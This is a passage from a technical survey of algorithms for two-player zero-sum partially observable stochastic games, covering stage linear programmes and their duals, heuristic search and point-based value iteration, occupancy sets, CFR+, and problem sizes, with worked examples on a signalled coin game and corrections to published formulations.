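$$\min_{\psi \ge 0,\; u} \; \sum_h u(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(h) \ge \sum_w \psi(w)\, M_w(h,a) \;\; \text{for all } h,a, \qquad \sum_w \psi(w) = 1.$$

*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* prints the dual with a single variable $v$ in place of the separate $u(h)$. That is correct only if player 1 has one history, as at stage 0. At stage 1 of the coin game, player 1 has two histories, "picked heads" and "picked tails". For $x = 2/3$ and the opposite-of-signal rule, $u$ is $-1/6$ for each history, so the correct value is their sum, $-1/3$, but the printed version would return $-1/6$.

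The dual also gives the new supporting vector for the backup. Because $M_w(h,a)$ includes the probability of $h$, dividing $u(h)$ by $m_1(h)$ gives an upper bound on player 1's payoff after $h$. In the example, dividing $-1/6$ by $2/3$ and by $1/3$ gives the vector in the table, $(-1/4, -1/2)$. The program stores this vector with the weights $\psi$ and the decision rule that player 2 used one stage earlier, and together they form a new continuation for the earlier stage.

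Player 2 can play the final policy by drawing a continuation with the stage-0 weights and using that continuation's decision rule. It then draws the next continuation with the weights stored in the current one, and so on. To get ordinary action probabilities instead, player 2 must weight each continuation by how likely it was to produce player 2's own past actions, as in Kuhn's theorem. Averaging the decision rules at every history with the original weights would be wrong.

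To keep play safe, poker programs such as DeepStack add an opening move, called a "gadget", to the remaining game when they re-solve it during play. The gadget represents the opponent's earlier chances to deviate, and it makes the subgame larger. The stage programmes need no gadget because the dual weights restore safety as the solutions pass back to earlier stages. The stage programmes also ignore histories with zero probability in the current occupancy state, whereas re-solving has to prepare a player for histories that the opponent's assumed policy rules out.

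### Heuristic search value iteration

The stage programmes need a set of occupancy states at which to compute vectors. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons developed for POMDPs, finds useful states by keeping an upper and a lower bound on the value and searching where the two bounds are far apart. HSVI also has a version for zero-sum games.

1. Start with uniformly random decision rules for both players, and with vectors that assume the largest possible reward at every remaining stage for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower bound.
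2. At the current occupancy state, solve player 1's stage programme with the upper bound and the mirror-image programme for player 2 with the lower bound. Both players thus choose optimistically.
3. Apply the two decision rules to get the next occupancy state, and repeat until the bounds there are close enough or the last stage is reached. Solve the last stage exactly.
4. Go back through the visited occupancy states, solve the dual programmes and store the new continuations for both players.
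5. Begin again from stage 0 until the bounds there differ by at most $\epsilon$.

In the coin game, the first upper bound is 2 whatever player 1 picks. If the solver breaks this tie in favour of heads, the search runs as follows.

| Search | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's best answers | New vector | Upper bound afterwards | Lower bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always tails | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
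| 2 | 0 | always heads | (2, −1) | 1/5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2/5 | opposite of signal | (−1/4, −1/2) | −1/3 | −2/5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | tie after a tails signal | none needed | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Each upper bound is the highest payoff player 1 could get against the continuations found so far. Each lower bound is the highest payoff guaranteed by any of the probabilities player 1 has tried. In the fourth search, the tie no longer matters because player 2's policy comes from the stage-0 weights of 8/9 and 1/9.

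When the two bounds at stage 0 differ by at most $\epsilon$, the stored policies form an approximate equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. Player 1's guarantee is at least the lower bound and player 2's is at most the upper bound, so the exploitabilities of the two policies add up to at most $\epsilon$.

Within a single search, the program stops at stage $t$ once the gap between the bounds is no larger than

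$$\epsilon - 2\rho\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{t-1}),$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive number. The formula is for undiscounted rewards. An ordinary POMDP has finitely many successors for each belief and action, but here every occupancy state has infinitely many successors, so the search might never visit the same one twice. The Lipschitz bound limits how much the value can change within distance $\rho$ of a visited occupancy state. Finitely many balls of radius $\rho$ cover all occupancy states, and the subtracted terms allow for the changes within the balls. The paper proves on this basis that the search ends after finitely many steps for any $\epsilon > 0$.

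The threshold must stay positive at every stage, so in the coin game, where $\lambda_0 = 3$, $\rho$ must be smaller than $\epsilon/6$. A ten-stage game with rewards in the same range needs $\rho < \epsilon/162$. A small $\rho$ leads to many searches, but a large $\rho$ makes the later thresholds strict and the searches long.

The guarantee is a poor guide to practical running times. The bound on the number of searches depends on the number of balls needed to cover the set of occupancy states, and the dimension of that set grows quickly. With two actions and two signals per player, there are 4,096 pairs of histories at stage 3, so the set has 4,095 dimensions. On the paper's benchmarks, solving the sequence-form programme was usually faster than solving the game stage by stage when the sequence-form programme finished within the time limit.

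The method also handles games without a last stage when future rewards are discounted, because rewards far in the future then matter so little that each search can stop after a bounded number of stages.

### Are past decision rules public?

An occupancy state depends on the decision rules of both players, but in a real game each player knows only their own. Researchers disagree about whether one may treat the past rules as public.

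Wiggers and colleagues do so in the last step of their paper. They turn the original game into one whose actions are decision rules and whose players receive no observations. They argue that, because both players are rational, we can assume they observe each other's decision rules. Under this assumption, the new game belongs to a class of games with shared observations, for which Ghosh and colleagues had already proved several results. Wiggers and colleagues conclude, for example, that games without a last stage have a value if both players must use policies with finite memory.

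Buffet and colleagues also call the decision rules public, but only in the planner's game. They point out that the two players of that game are not the players of the original game.

The assumption is harmless in cooperative problems because the agents share a goal, can agree on a joint policy before the start, and have no reason to depart from it secretly. If both players in the coin game wanted to maximise the payoff, they would agree always to pick heads and would earn 2. Player 2 could safely ignore a tails signal, because player 1 would not break the agreement.

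Delage and colleagues reject the assumption for zero-sum games, where the players want to deceive each other. They use matching pennies to show what can go wrong. If player 2 could see player 1's decision rule, "always heads" would be a good response to a fair coin, since player 2 could switch as soon as player 1 stopped using the coin.

In the signalled coin, showing player 2 the probability $x$ with which player 1 picks heads leaves the value unchanged but affects which policies are safe. Player 2 can choose the best answers for the $x$ it sees, and no $x$ earns player 1 more than $-1/3$, the value of the original game. Player 2 can also safely break the tie at $x = 2/3$ either way, because it would see any other $x$ and respond to it. In the original game, player 2 cannot see $x$ and has to use the same answers for every $x$.

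The objection therefore does not undermine the concave and convex structure. Delage and colleagues prove the minimax theorem and the Bellman equation for occupancy states without assuming that anyone observes past decision rules, and conclude that the structure still holds. Cunha and colleagues assign the planning to a trusted third party, which knows both policies because it proposes them. The players never need to know the occupancy state, because each receives a finished policy that depends only on their private history.

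## Keeping each stage's linear programme small

The stage programmes of the previous section have one inequality for each stored continuation, and each continuation fixes a complete decision rule for player 2. A deterministic decision rule assigns an action to every history, so there are $|A_2|^{|H_2|}$ such rules, where $H_2$ is the set of player 2's histories at the stage. In a game with two actions and two signals per player, each player has 64 histories at stage 3 and therefore $2^{64}$ deterministic decision rules, about 18 billion billion. No computer can solve a matrix game with a row or column for each rule. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024) point out in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* that heuristic search value iteration avoids this problem by considering only the decision rules found in earlier searches.

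Once player 1's policy is fixed, however, player 2 can find the best action after each history separately instead of choosing a whole decision rule at once. If the signal in the coin game had ten possible values instead of two, player 2 would have 1,024 decision rules but only 20 pairs of a signal and an answer. The sequence-form programme already uses this, with one value for each of player 2's histories. The same research group has found three ways to use it within a single stage.

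### A reduction that loses nothing

The first comes from Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, who turn the original game into a stochastic game between two planners. They call such a reduction lossless if it meets three conditions:

- Every pair of policies has the same expected reward in both games.
- Every equilibrium of one game corresponds to an equilibrium of the other.
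- The new game gives the players no extra information and hides nothing they had before.

The recursion over occupancy states fails the second condition. Its planner picks decision rules for an occupancy state that neither player can see. These rules are not guaranteed to be safe, as the tie in the signalled coin example showed.

The 2025 reduction therefore gives each player a separate state, called an occupancy set. It contains every occupancy state compatible with that player's past decision rules, whatever the opponent has done. If player 1 picks heads in the signalled coin with probability 2/3, player 1's occupancy set at stage 1 contains only the occupancy state for 2/3. Player 2 has had no real choice yet, so player 2's set contains the occupancy states for all probabilities from 0 to 1. The two sets share only the true occupancy state. Each set changes only through its own player's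 decision rules, so the paper calls the new game "transition-independent".

Player 2 now looks for the decision rule with the smallest worst-case payoff over the whole set. Suppose player 2 always answers a heads signal with tails, and answers a tails signal with heads with probability $y$. Player 1 then earns $-1 + \tfrac34 y$ by picking heads and $1 - \tfrac32 y$ by picking tails. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at $y = 8/9$, where both are $-1/3$. This rule is the safe policy, and no tie arises.

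Optimising over whole sets is difficult, but their values follow from those of single occupancy states. Player 2's set is worth

$$\max_{\sigma \in X_2} \big[\, \text{expected reward so far} + V_t(\sigma) \,\big],$$

and player 1's set is worth the corresponding minimum. The proof swaps a maximum and a minimum. The swap works because occupancy sets are convex: with one player's policy fixed, the occupancy state is linear in the other's realisation weights. An algorithm can therefore compute $V_t$ for single occupancy states and use the sets only to define which policies are safe.

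### Sets of supporting vectors

Cunha and colleagues had already found a representation of $V_t$ that holds for all occupancy states at once. In the form that Escudie and colleagues use,

$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\Gamma \in \mathcal{G}_t} \; \sum_g \; \min_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \; \sum_{s,h} \sigma(s,h,g)\, \alpha(s,h).$$

Each set $\Gamma$ corresponds to one policy of player 1 for the remaining stages. Each supporting vector $\alpha$ in $\Gamma$ corresponds to one deterministic plan of player 2 and contains player 1's expected payoff for each pair of hidden state and player 1 history. The minimum is inside the sum over $g$, so player 2 can choose a different plan after each history. Player 1 has infinitely many policies, so an exact representation may need infinitely many sets, but a program stores only finitely many.

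At stage 1 of the signalled coin, player 1 has nothing left to decide, so one set of vectors is enough. It contains $(2, -1)$ for the answer heads and $(-1, 1)$ for the answer tails, where the two entries are the payoffs if player 1 picked heads and if player 1 picked tails. Suppose player 1 picks heads with probability 2/3. The part of the occupancy state with a heads signal is then $(1/2, 1/12)$, where the answer heads is worth $11/12$ and the answer tails is worth $-5/12$. The part with a tails signal is $(1/6, 1/4)$, where both answers are worth $1/12$. Adding the minimum for each signal gives $-5/12 + 1/12 = -1/3$.

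The previous section used four vectors for the same stage, one per decision rule, all computed for a fixed signal accuracy. The vector for answering with the opposite of the signal, $(-1/4, -1/2)$, is correct only if the signal is right 75% of the time. The two new vectors are correct for any accuracy, because the accuracy enters through $\sigma$. For the same reason, they need no Lipschitz penalty when the conditional part of the occupancy state changes.

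Public observations split the problem further. If both players see the same announcement, the value is the average of the values after each possible announcement, and an algorithm can solve a separate stage linear programme for each announcement.

### The greedy programme and its dual

Suppose a program has stored a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of sets for stage $t+1$ and needs player 1's best decision rule at an occupancy state $\sigma$ of stage $t$. For each vector $\alpha$, it first computes

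$$G_\alpha(h,a;g,d,z) = \sum_s \sigma(s,h,g) \Big[ \frac{r_t(s,a,d)}{|Z_2|} + \sum_{s',z_1} p_t(s',z_1,z \mid s,a,d)\, \alpha(s',haz_1) \Big],$$

where $z$ is player 2's next signal and $|Z_2|$ is the number of such signals. These are fixed numbers. The programme adds them up over all signals, so each one carries an equal share of the immediate reward. The 2025 appendix leaves out the division by $|Z_2|$, which would count the reward once for every signal. The 2024 version includes it.

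The main variable is $\theta(a,\Gamma \mid h)$, the probability that player 1 takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then continues with the policy belonging to $\Gamma$. The greedy programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\theta \ge 0,\, f,\, \beta} \;\; & \sum_g f(g)\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & f(g) \le \sum_{\Gamma} \sum_z \beta_\Gamma(g,d,z) && \text{for all } g, d,\\
& \beta_\Gamma(g,d,z) \le \sum_{h,a} \theta(a,\Gamma \mid h)\, G_\alpha(h,a;g,d,z) && \text{for all } \Gamma,\ \alpha \in \Gamma,\ g, d, z,\\
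& \sum_{a,\Gamma} \theta(a,\Gamma \mid h) = 1 && \text{for all } h.
\end{aligned}$$

In the first inequality, player 2 must commit to an action $d$ before seeing the signal $z$, while in the second, player 2 can pick the best reply after each signal. Player 1's decision rule is $\pi_1(a \mid h) = \sum_\Gamma \theta(a,\Gamma \mid h)$.

This version is from the appendix of the 2025 paper. The main-text version combines the replies to all signals into one function, so a set of 50 vectors can produce 2,500 functions with two signals and 125,000 with three. It also lets player 2 choose a different action for each $\Gamma$, as if player 2 knew which continuation player 1 would use. Suppose player 2 moves first in matching pennies, and the program has stored player 1's continuations "answer heads" and "answer tails". The appendix version mixes them equally and finds the correct value of 0. In the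 main-text version, player 2 avoids a match against each continuation, and the result is −1, which is a valid lower bound but also the lowest payoff in the game. Storing the equal mixture as a third continuation would give the correct value.

The dual finds player 2's worst-case reply:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\kappa \ge 0,\, \mu,\, u} \;\; & \sum_h u(h)\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & u(h) \ge \sum_{g,d,z} \sum_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \kappa_\Gamma(\alpha,g,d,z)\, G_\alpha(h,a;g,d,z) && \text{for all } h, a, \Gamma,\\
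& \sum_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \kappa_\Gamma(\alpha,g,d,z) = \mu(d \mid g) && \text{for all } \Gamma, g, d, z,\\
& \sum_d \mu(d \mid g) = 1 && \text{for all } g.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ is player 2's decision rule, and $\kappa$ divides the probability of each action among the possible later replies. In the dual for their main-text version, Escudie and colleagues index $u$ by player 2's histories. The index must refer to player 1's histories, because $u(h)$ is the multiplier of the equation that makes player 1's probabilities after $h$ add up to 1.

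With 64 histories per player, two actions, two signals and 20 stored sets of 50 vectors each, the greedy programme is large but manageable, with 7,744 variables and about 256,000 inequalities.

### Point-based value iteration for games

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI) for POMDPs in 2003. It computes supporting vectors only at a sample of beliefs. The version for games samples occupancy states and alternates between two sweeps.

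1. Going from the last stage to the first, solve the greedy programme at every sampled occupancy state and add a new set of vectors to the collection for that stage.
2. Going forwards, apply decision rules to the sampled states to generate new ones. Keep a new state only if it adds something far enough from the existing sample.

Distance here is measured between conditional distributions, each of which is the distribution of the hidden state and player 1's history given one history of player 2. For each sampled conditional distribution, the new set in step 1 contains one vector, player 2's best reply there to the policy that $\theta$ describes. Escudie and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that PBVI, unlike heuristic search value iteration, cannot guide its search by the gap between two bounds, because the sets represent only a pessimistic estimate for player 1.

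To get a policy, the 2025 method solves the greedy programme at the initial state, takes player 2's worst-case decision rule from the dual, computes the next occupancy state and repeats. This takes much less computation than working with entire occupancy sets, but it can bring back the tie. If player 2 follows the same procedure with the roles reversed in the signalled coin, it reaches the occupancy state for 2/3, where both answers to a tails signal solve the last programme. Storing the solution $\theta$ that produced each set with that set is safer. The player then draws each action together with the next continuation, much as in heuristic search value iteration.

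Escudie and colleagues bound the exploitability in terms of how densely the samples cover the conditional distributions. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any reachable conditional distribution to the nearest sampled one, $m$ the largest absolute reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Then

$$\text{exploitability} \;\le\; 4m\delta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (t+1)\,\gamma^t \;=\; \frac{4m\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[1 + T\gamma^{T+1} - (T+1)\gamma^{T}\Big].$$

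The paper gives the closed form on the right, which requires $\gamma < 1$. Its benchmarks don't discount rewards, so their bound comes from the sum, which equals $2m\delta\,T(T+1)$. For the signalled coin this is $24\delta$, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0004. In a ten-stage game with rewards of the same size, the bound is $440\delta$.

Half of the bound covers the gap between the game's value and the program's estimate. The other half covers the amount by which the estimate can exceed what the policy guarantees. Suppose the program has sampled only the case in which player 1 always picks heads. Player 2's best answer is then tails after either signal, so the set contains only the vector $(-1, 1)$. The program's estimate for picking tails at stage 0 is therefore 1, but player 2 can answer heads and hold player 1 to −1. The 2024 paper bounded only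 the first gap, so its bound is half as large.

The proof of the bound also assumes that the stored values are as good as a fresh backup at every mixture of the sampled conditional distributions. This can fail in the signalled coin with the roles reversed. Player 1's two picks produce two distributions of player 2's signal, and a single sampled occupancy state with probability 2/3 of heads contains both. So $\delta$ is zero, and the bound implies a perfect policy for player 2. But one backup at that state may store only the rule of answering with the opposite of the signal, whose exploitability is 1/12. The sample must also include different mixtures of player 1's picks.

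### One player at a time

In the greedy programme, player 1's decision rule appears in every one of the long list of inequalities. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, separate the two players' choices. The Bellman equation already maximises over player 1's rule and then minimises over player 2's, so one can insert an intermediate point between the two:

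$$\sigma^+(s,h,a,g) = \sigma(s,h,g)\,\pi_1(a \mid h), \qquad V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\pi_1} V_t^+(\sigma^+).$$

$V_t^+$ is the value after player 1's rule is fixed but before player 2's is. The planner's calculation is sequential, but in the game both players still act at the same time, and player 2 does not learn $\pi_1$. The paper proves that this reformulation is also lossless.

The function $V_t^+$ has the same shape as $V_t$, except that its vectors also depend on player 1's action. To choose player 1's rule, the program takes each stored set $\Gamma$ for the intermediate point in turn and solves

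$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi_1 \ge 0,\, w} \;\; & \sum_g w(g)\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & w(g) \le \sum_{s,h,a} \sigma(s,h,g)\, \pi_1(a \mid h)\, \alpha(s,h,a) && \text{for all } g,\ \alpha \in \Gamma,\\
& \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid h) = 1 && \text{for all } h.
\end{aligned}$$

It keeps the rule and the set with the highest value. Neither player 2's actions nor the next signals appear, because the vectors already account for them.

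At stage 0 of the signalled coin, suppose the program has sampled intermediate points where the probability of heads is 0, 2/5 and 1. Player 2's best replies there give the vectors $(2,-1)$, $(-1/4,-1/2)$ and $(-1,1)$. With all three in one set, the linear programme returns a probability of 2/3 for heads and the value $-1/3$. They must share a set because, if each had its own, player 1 could choose the most favourable reply, and always picking heads would seem to earn 2. The paper's formal construction builds a set from a single point, but its pseudocode avoids the problem by passing the whole sample to the update.

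The second programme produces the vectors for the intermediate point. With player 1's rule fixed, the coefficients are sums over player 1's histories and actions, so they need no index for either:

$$Q_\alpha(g,d,z) = \sum_{s,h,a} \sigma^+(s,h,a,g) \Big[ \frac{r_t(s,a,d)}{|Z_2|} + \sum_{s',z_1} p_t(s',z_1,z \mid s,a,d)\, \alpha(s',haz_1) \Big].$$

Using the sets $\Gamma$ stored for stage $t+1$, the program solves

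$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\lambda \ge 0,\, v,\, w} \;\; & \sum_g v(g)\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & v(g) \le \sum_\Gamma \sum_z w_\Gamma(g,d,z) && \text{for all } g, d,\\
& w_\Gamma(g,d,z) \le \lambda(\Gamma)\, Q_\alpha(g,d,z) && \text{for all } \Gamma,\ \alpha \in \Gamma,\ g, d, z,\\
& \sum_\Gamma \lambda(\Gamma) = 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The weights $\lambda$ mix player 1's continuations. Player 2's decision rule consists of the multipliers of the first group of inequalities. For each history $g$ and action $d$, the solution also gives a new vector, the $\lambda$-weighted sum of player 2's best replies after each signal.

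### A missing index in the second programme

In the paper, $w$ appears without the index $d$, as $w_\Gamma(g,z)$. The second group of inequalities must still hold for every $d$, so $w_\Gamma(g,z)$ cannot exceed the smallest value over all of player 2's actions. As printed, the programme therefore lets player 2 choose a different action for each later signal, and even for each of player 1's continuations, although player 2 has to act before seeing the signal.

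Suppose player 2 calls heads or tails, and then both players see a fair coin land. If the call was wrong, player 2 pays player 1 one unit at the next stage, so the game is worth 1/2. With the index, the call "heads" contributes 0 if the coin lands heads and 1/2 if it lands tails, for a total of 1/2, and the call "tails" gives the same total. Without the index, each outcome contributes the smaller of 0 and 1/2, so the programme returns 0.

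The rest of the paper shows that the index belongs there. The lemma behind the programme minimises over player 2's decision rule before it splits the value by signal. The appendix builds each new vector for one history and one action, holding that action fixed as it sums over signals. The corresponding variable in the greedy programme also has the index, in both the 2024 and the 2025 papers. However, the appendix omits the index again when it counts variables, so its leading term should be $|H_2||A_2||Z_2||\mathcal{G}|$, not $|H_2||Z_2||\mathcal{G}|$. The number of inequalities does not change.

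### Where the saving comes from

With the index, the second programme has almost the same number of inequalities as the greedy programme, about 256,000 in the example with 64 histories. But each of the 256,000 inequalities for $w$ contains only two variables, while each one in the greedy programme can contain 129, because all 128 of player 1's probabilities for a given set appear in it.

The second programme can shrink further. Since $\lambda(\Gamma)$ is never negative and $Q_\alpha$ is a fixed number, the program can find the smallest $Q_\alpha$ for each combination of $\Gamma$, $g$, $d$ and $z$ in advance. The variables $w$ then disappear, and what remains is

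$$v(g) \le \sum_\Gamma \lambda(\Gamma) \sum_z \min_{\alpha \in \Gamma} Q_\alpha(g,d,z) \quad \text{for all } g, d.$$

In the example, this leaves 84 variables and 128 inequalities. Player 1's linear programme has 192 variables and 3,200 inequalities for a set of 50 vectors, and the code solves it once for each of the 20 sets. However, the sweeps have twice as many steps and need samples for both kinds of points. In the experiments, the sequential version was still faster on most of the larger problems.

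Escudie and colleagues use the two programmes only to compute values. They extract the final policies with the 2025 paper's method, which is based on occupancy sets. Player 2's rule in the second programme is a best reply to a known $\pi_1$, the same situation that produced the unsafe answers in the signalled coin.

### Polynomial in what?

The 2026 paper proves that the sequential backup takes time polynomial in the number of reachable histories and the number of stored sets and vectors. The size of the 2025 greedy programme is polynomial in the same quantities. Neither bound is polynomial in the horizon. With two actions and two signals per player, and still 20 sets of 50 vectors, the greedy programme grows as follows.

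| Stage | Histories per player | Deterministic decision rules per player | Inequalities for replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 64 | about $10^{19}$ | 256,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about $10^{308}$ | about 4 million |
| 8 | 65,536 | about $10^{19{,}728}$ | about 262 million |

Moving from decision rules to histories removes one of two sources of exponential growth, as the history programme did for a single decision maker. A better backup is unlikely to remove the other, because a POMDP is a zero-sum POSG in which player 2 has only dummy actions, and solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete.

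The number of stored vectors won't stay at 50 either. An exact set can need one vector for every deterministic plan of player 2. PBVI stores at most one per sampled conditional distribution, but each expansion can double the sample, and covering the space to within a given $\delta$ takes more points as its dimension grows. The 2025 paper offers two kinds of pruning. One discards sets that are not the best at any sampled occupancy state. The other discards a sampled state if another state's set already gives its value to within a small tolerance. Escudie and colleagues warn that using both can compound the errors and may forfeit the formal guarantee.

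### Conservative policy iteration

In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues proposed conservative policy iteration, which keeps one policy per player instead of building a collection of sets. It improves both policies along the path they produce. For each player, it evaluates the current policy against the opponent's best reply, then finds the decision rule that would be best at one stage if the player followed the current policy from the next stage on.

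For player 1, this leaves a single set $\Lambda$ of vectors for the next stage, one for each relevant reply by player 2. The sum over continuations in the greedy programme disappears, and the stage programme becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi_1 \ge 0,\, f,\, \beta} \;\; & \sum_g f(g)\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & f(g) \le \sum_z \beta(g,d,z) && \text{for all } g, d,\\
& \beta(g,d,z) \le \sum_{h,a} \pi_1(a \mid h)\, G_\alpha(h,a;g,d,z) && \text{for all } \alpha \in \Lambda,\ g, d, z,\\
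& \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid h) = 1 && \text{for all } h.
\end{aligned}$$

With 64 histories and 50 vectors, it has 448 variables and about 13,000 inequalities. Player 2 solves the mirror-image programme.

Each iteration first follows the current policies forwards and computes one occupancy state per stage. On the way back, it solves one programme per player at each stage. It does not adopt the solution $\hat\pi_t$ outright but averages it into the earlier ones and adds some exploration:

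$$\bar\pi_t \leftarrow (1-\eta_k)\,\bar\pi_t + \eta_k\,\hat\pi_t, \qquad \pi_t \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon_k)\,\bar\pi_t + \varepsilon_k\, u_t.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size in iteration $k$, and $u_t$ is an exploratory decision rule. Exploration decreases over time but never stops, because without it some histories would drop to probability zero and the stage programmes would no longer optimise the players' decisions there. The policies can be read off directly, since $\bar\pi_t$ already consists of action probabilities for private histories. But, as with stored continuations, averaging these probabilities one history at a time does not give a random mixture of the successive policies.

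Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that the new formulation isn't a strict lossless reduction. It replaces the opponent with a virtual player who acts on conditional distributions that depend on the first player's past decision rules, which a real opponent does not know. The formulation still gives the correct worst-case value of a fixed policy, which is what the algorithm uses it for.

Under the convergence theorem, the policies almost surely approach the set of Nash equilibria. The theorem assumes that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with $\eta_k = 1/(k+1)$. It also assumes that the noise from exploration is well behaved and that the updates stay close to a continuous-time process. The introduction lists two further assumptions, exact stage solutions and sufficient coverage of the occupancy states.

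The condition on step sizes would not be enough for the guarantee without the theorem's other conditions. Suppose that in the signalled coin the initial policies and the exploration are both uniform. If $\Lambda$ contains both of player 2's answers, player 1's programme returns a probability of 2/3 for heads in every iteration. The exploration keeps the actual probability slightly below 2/3, so player 2's best answer to a tails signal is always heads. Player 2's average therefore approaches always answering with the opposite of the signal and never reaches the safe mixture of 8/9 and 1/9. Its exploitability stays near 1/12.

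## Choosing a method: sizes, running times and solution quality

The choice of method depends mainly on how many variables a problem needs. With hidden information, that depends on the number of possible histories, so a method that solves a four-stage game in seconds may fail on the same game with ten stages.

### Counting variables

A Markov decision process with 4 states, 2 actions and 10 stages needs only 80 variables, one for each combination of state, action and stage. A player who sees one of two signals at each stage instead of the state has 349,525 histories over 10 stages. In a zero-sum game between two such players, the sequence-form programme has 699,050 weights for one player and 349,525 values for the other. The programme therefore has just over a million variables and the same number of constraints.

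Solvers can handle a million variables if the constraints are sparse, meaning that almost all coefficients are zero. In this game, up to 60% of the payoff matrix's entries can be nonzero. That is up to 293 billion entries, which would take 3.5 terabytes to store as eight-byte numbers with four-byte indices.

The matrix is sparser when the players observe more of each other. If each signal reports the opponent's last action without error, each history of one player is compatible with exactly one history of the other, and the matrix has only about 1.4 million nonzero entries. Poker is closer to this case because the bets are public and only the cards are private.

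Merging equivalent histories can shrink the programme further. *Lossless Abstraction of Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) used this method to reduce the linear programme for Rhode Island Hold'em from about 91 million rows and as many columns to about 1.2 million of each. A commercial solver then took almost eight days to solve the smaller programme.

### Solvers for large sequence-form programmes

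Column generation starts with a small part of the programme and adds variables only when they could improve the solution. For games, the usual version is the double-oracle method. It solves a restricted game in which each player may use only a few plans, computes each player's best response in the full game, and adds these responses to the restricted game. When neither response gives its player a better payoff than the current solution, that solution is an equilibrium of the full game.

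In the signalled coin, if player 1 starts with heads and player 2 with "always tails", the method finds player 2's plans in the same order as HSVI. It reaches the value of −1/3 without needing player 2's fourth plan, which is to repeat the signal.

Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, apply the idea to sequences of actions instead of complete plans. In their tests on patrolling, board and card games, the algorithm saved a lot of time when some equilibrium used few sequences, and it saved memory even when the equilibrium used many.

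First-order methods keep the whole programme but avoid the computationally demanding matrix factorisations of interior-point solvers. Each iteration multiplies the payoff matrix by the players' current weights, then adjusts the weights. A program can calculate these products by traversing the game, without storing the matrix. *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games* (Hoda, Gilpin and colleagues, 2010) develops a version whose number of iterations grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ for an error of $\epsilon$. It reports approximate equilibria for games over 10,000 times larger than earlier methods could handle. But every iteration still has to account for all the matrix entries. At a billion entries per second, one multiplication in the ten-stage game above takes about five minutes.

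### CFR+

The main alternative to linear programming is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The algorithm plays the game against itself and, at every history, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. Tammelin's CFR+ of 2014 is a faster variant.

Let $v^k(h,a)$ be the counterfactual value of action $a$ after history $h$ in iteration $k$. This is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ there, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to $h$. The regret for not having taken $a$ is

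$$r^k(h,a) = v^k(h,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi^k(a' \mid h)\, v^k(h,a').$$

CFR+ adds up these regrets, resets negative totals to zero, and chooses actions in proportion to the totals:

$$Q^k(h,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^{k-1}(h,a) + r^k(h,a)\}, \qquad \pi^{k+1}(a \mid h) = \frac{Q^k(h,a)}{\sum_{a'} Q^k(h,a')}.$$

If all totals at a history are zero, it chooses uniformly. The players take turns updating.

Suppose both players of the signalled coin start with uniform probabilities. After a tails signal, player 2's regret is 3/16 for heads and −3/16 for tails. Resetting the negative total to 0 gives totals of 3/16 and 0, so player 2 switches to heads. After a heads signal, player 2 switches to tails. Player 1 responds by always picking heads. In the next iteration, player 2's regret for tails after a tails signal is 3/4. The totals become 3/16 and 12/16, so player 2 answers heads with probability 1/5. Without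 the reset, the old −3/16 would have slowed the change, and the probability would be 1/4.

The current policies can keep swinging in this way, so the program returns an average. CFR+ averages the realisation weights and gives iteration $k$ a weight proportional to $k$. The bound on the error after $K$ iterations is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Reducing the error tenfold could therefore take a hundred times as many iterations, although CFR+ usually needs far fewer in practice.

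CFR+ needs no linear-programming solver, and one can stop it at any time and use the current average strategy. It stores only two numbers per history and action, or about 11 megabytes per player for the ten-stage game. As with first-order methods, the slow part is going through the whole game in every iteration.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) applies CFR+ to a game with over ten trillion histories, even after merging equivalent ones. The computation took about 900 core-years and left an exploitability of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand.

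### The benchmarks

Research on zero-sum POSGs mostly uses a small set of test games. In the tiger games, one room contains a tiger and the other a treasure, and each player can listen for noisy clues or open a door. Wiggers introduced the Adversarial and Competitive versions. In Recycling, two robots with limited batteries collect rubbish. In the multi-agent broadcast channel (MABC), two senders share a channel that can carry only one message at a time. Recycling and MABC were originally cooperative, and researchers made them competitive by having player 2 minimise the reward.

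Matching Pennies has the same payoffs as the signalled coin but no signal, and it repeats over several stages. The sizes and rewards below come from Escudie and colleagues, and the history counts follow from them.

| Game | Hidden states | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Signals per player | Reward per stage | Player 1's histories, 5 stages | Player 1's histories, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
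| Adversarial Tiger | 2 | 3 and 2 | 2 | −1.25 to 0.75 | 1,555 | 12 million |
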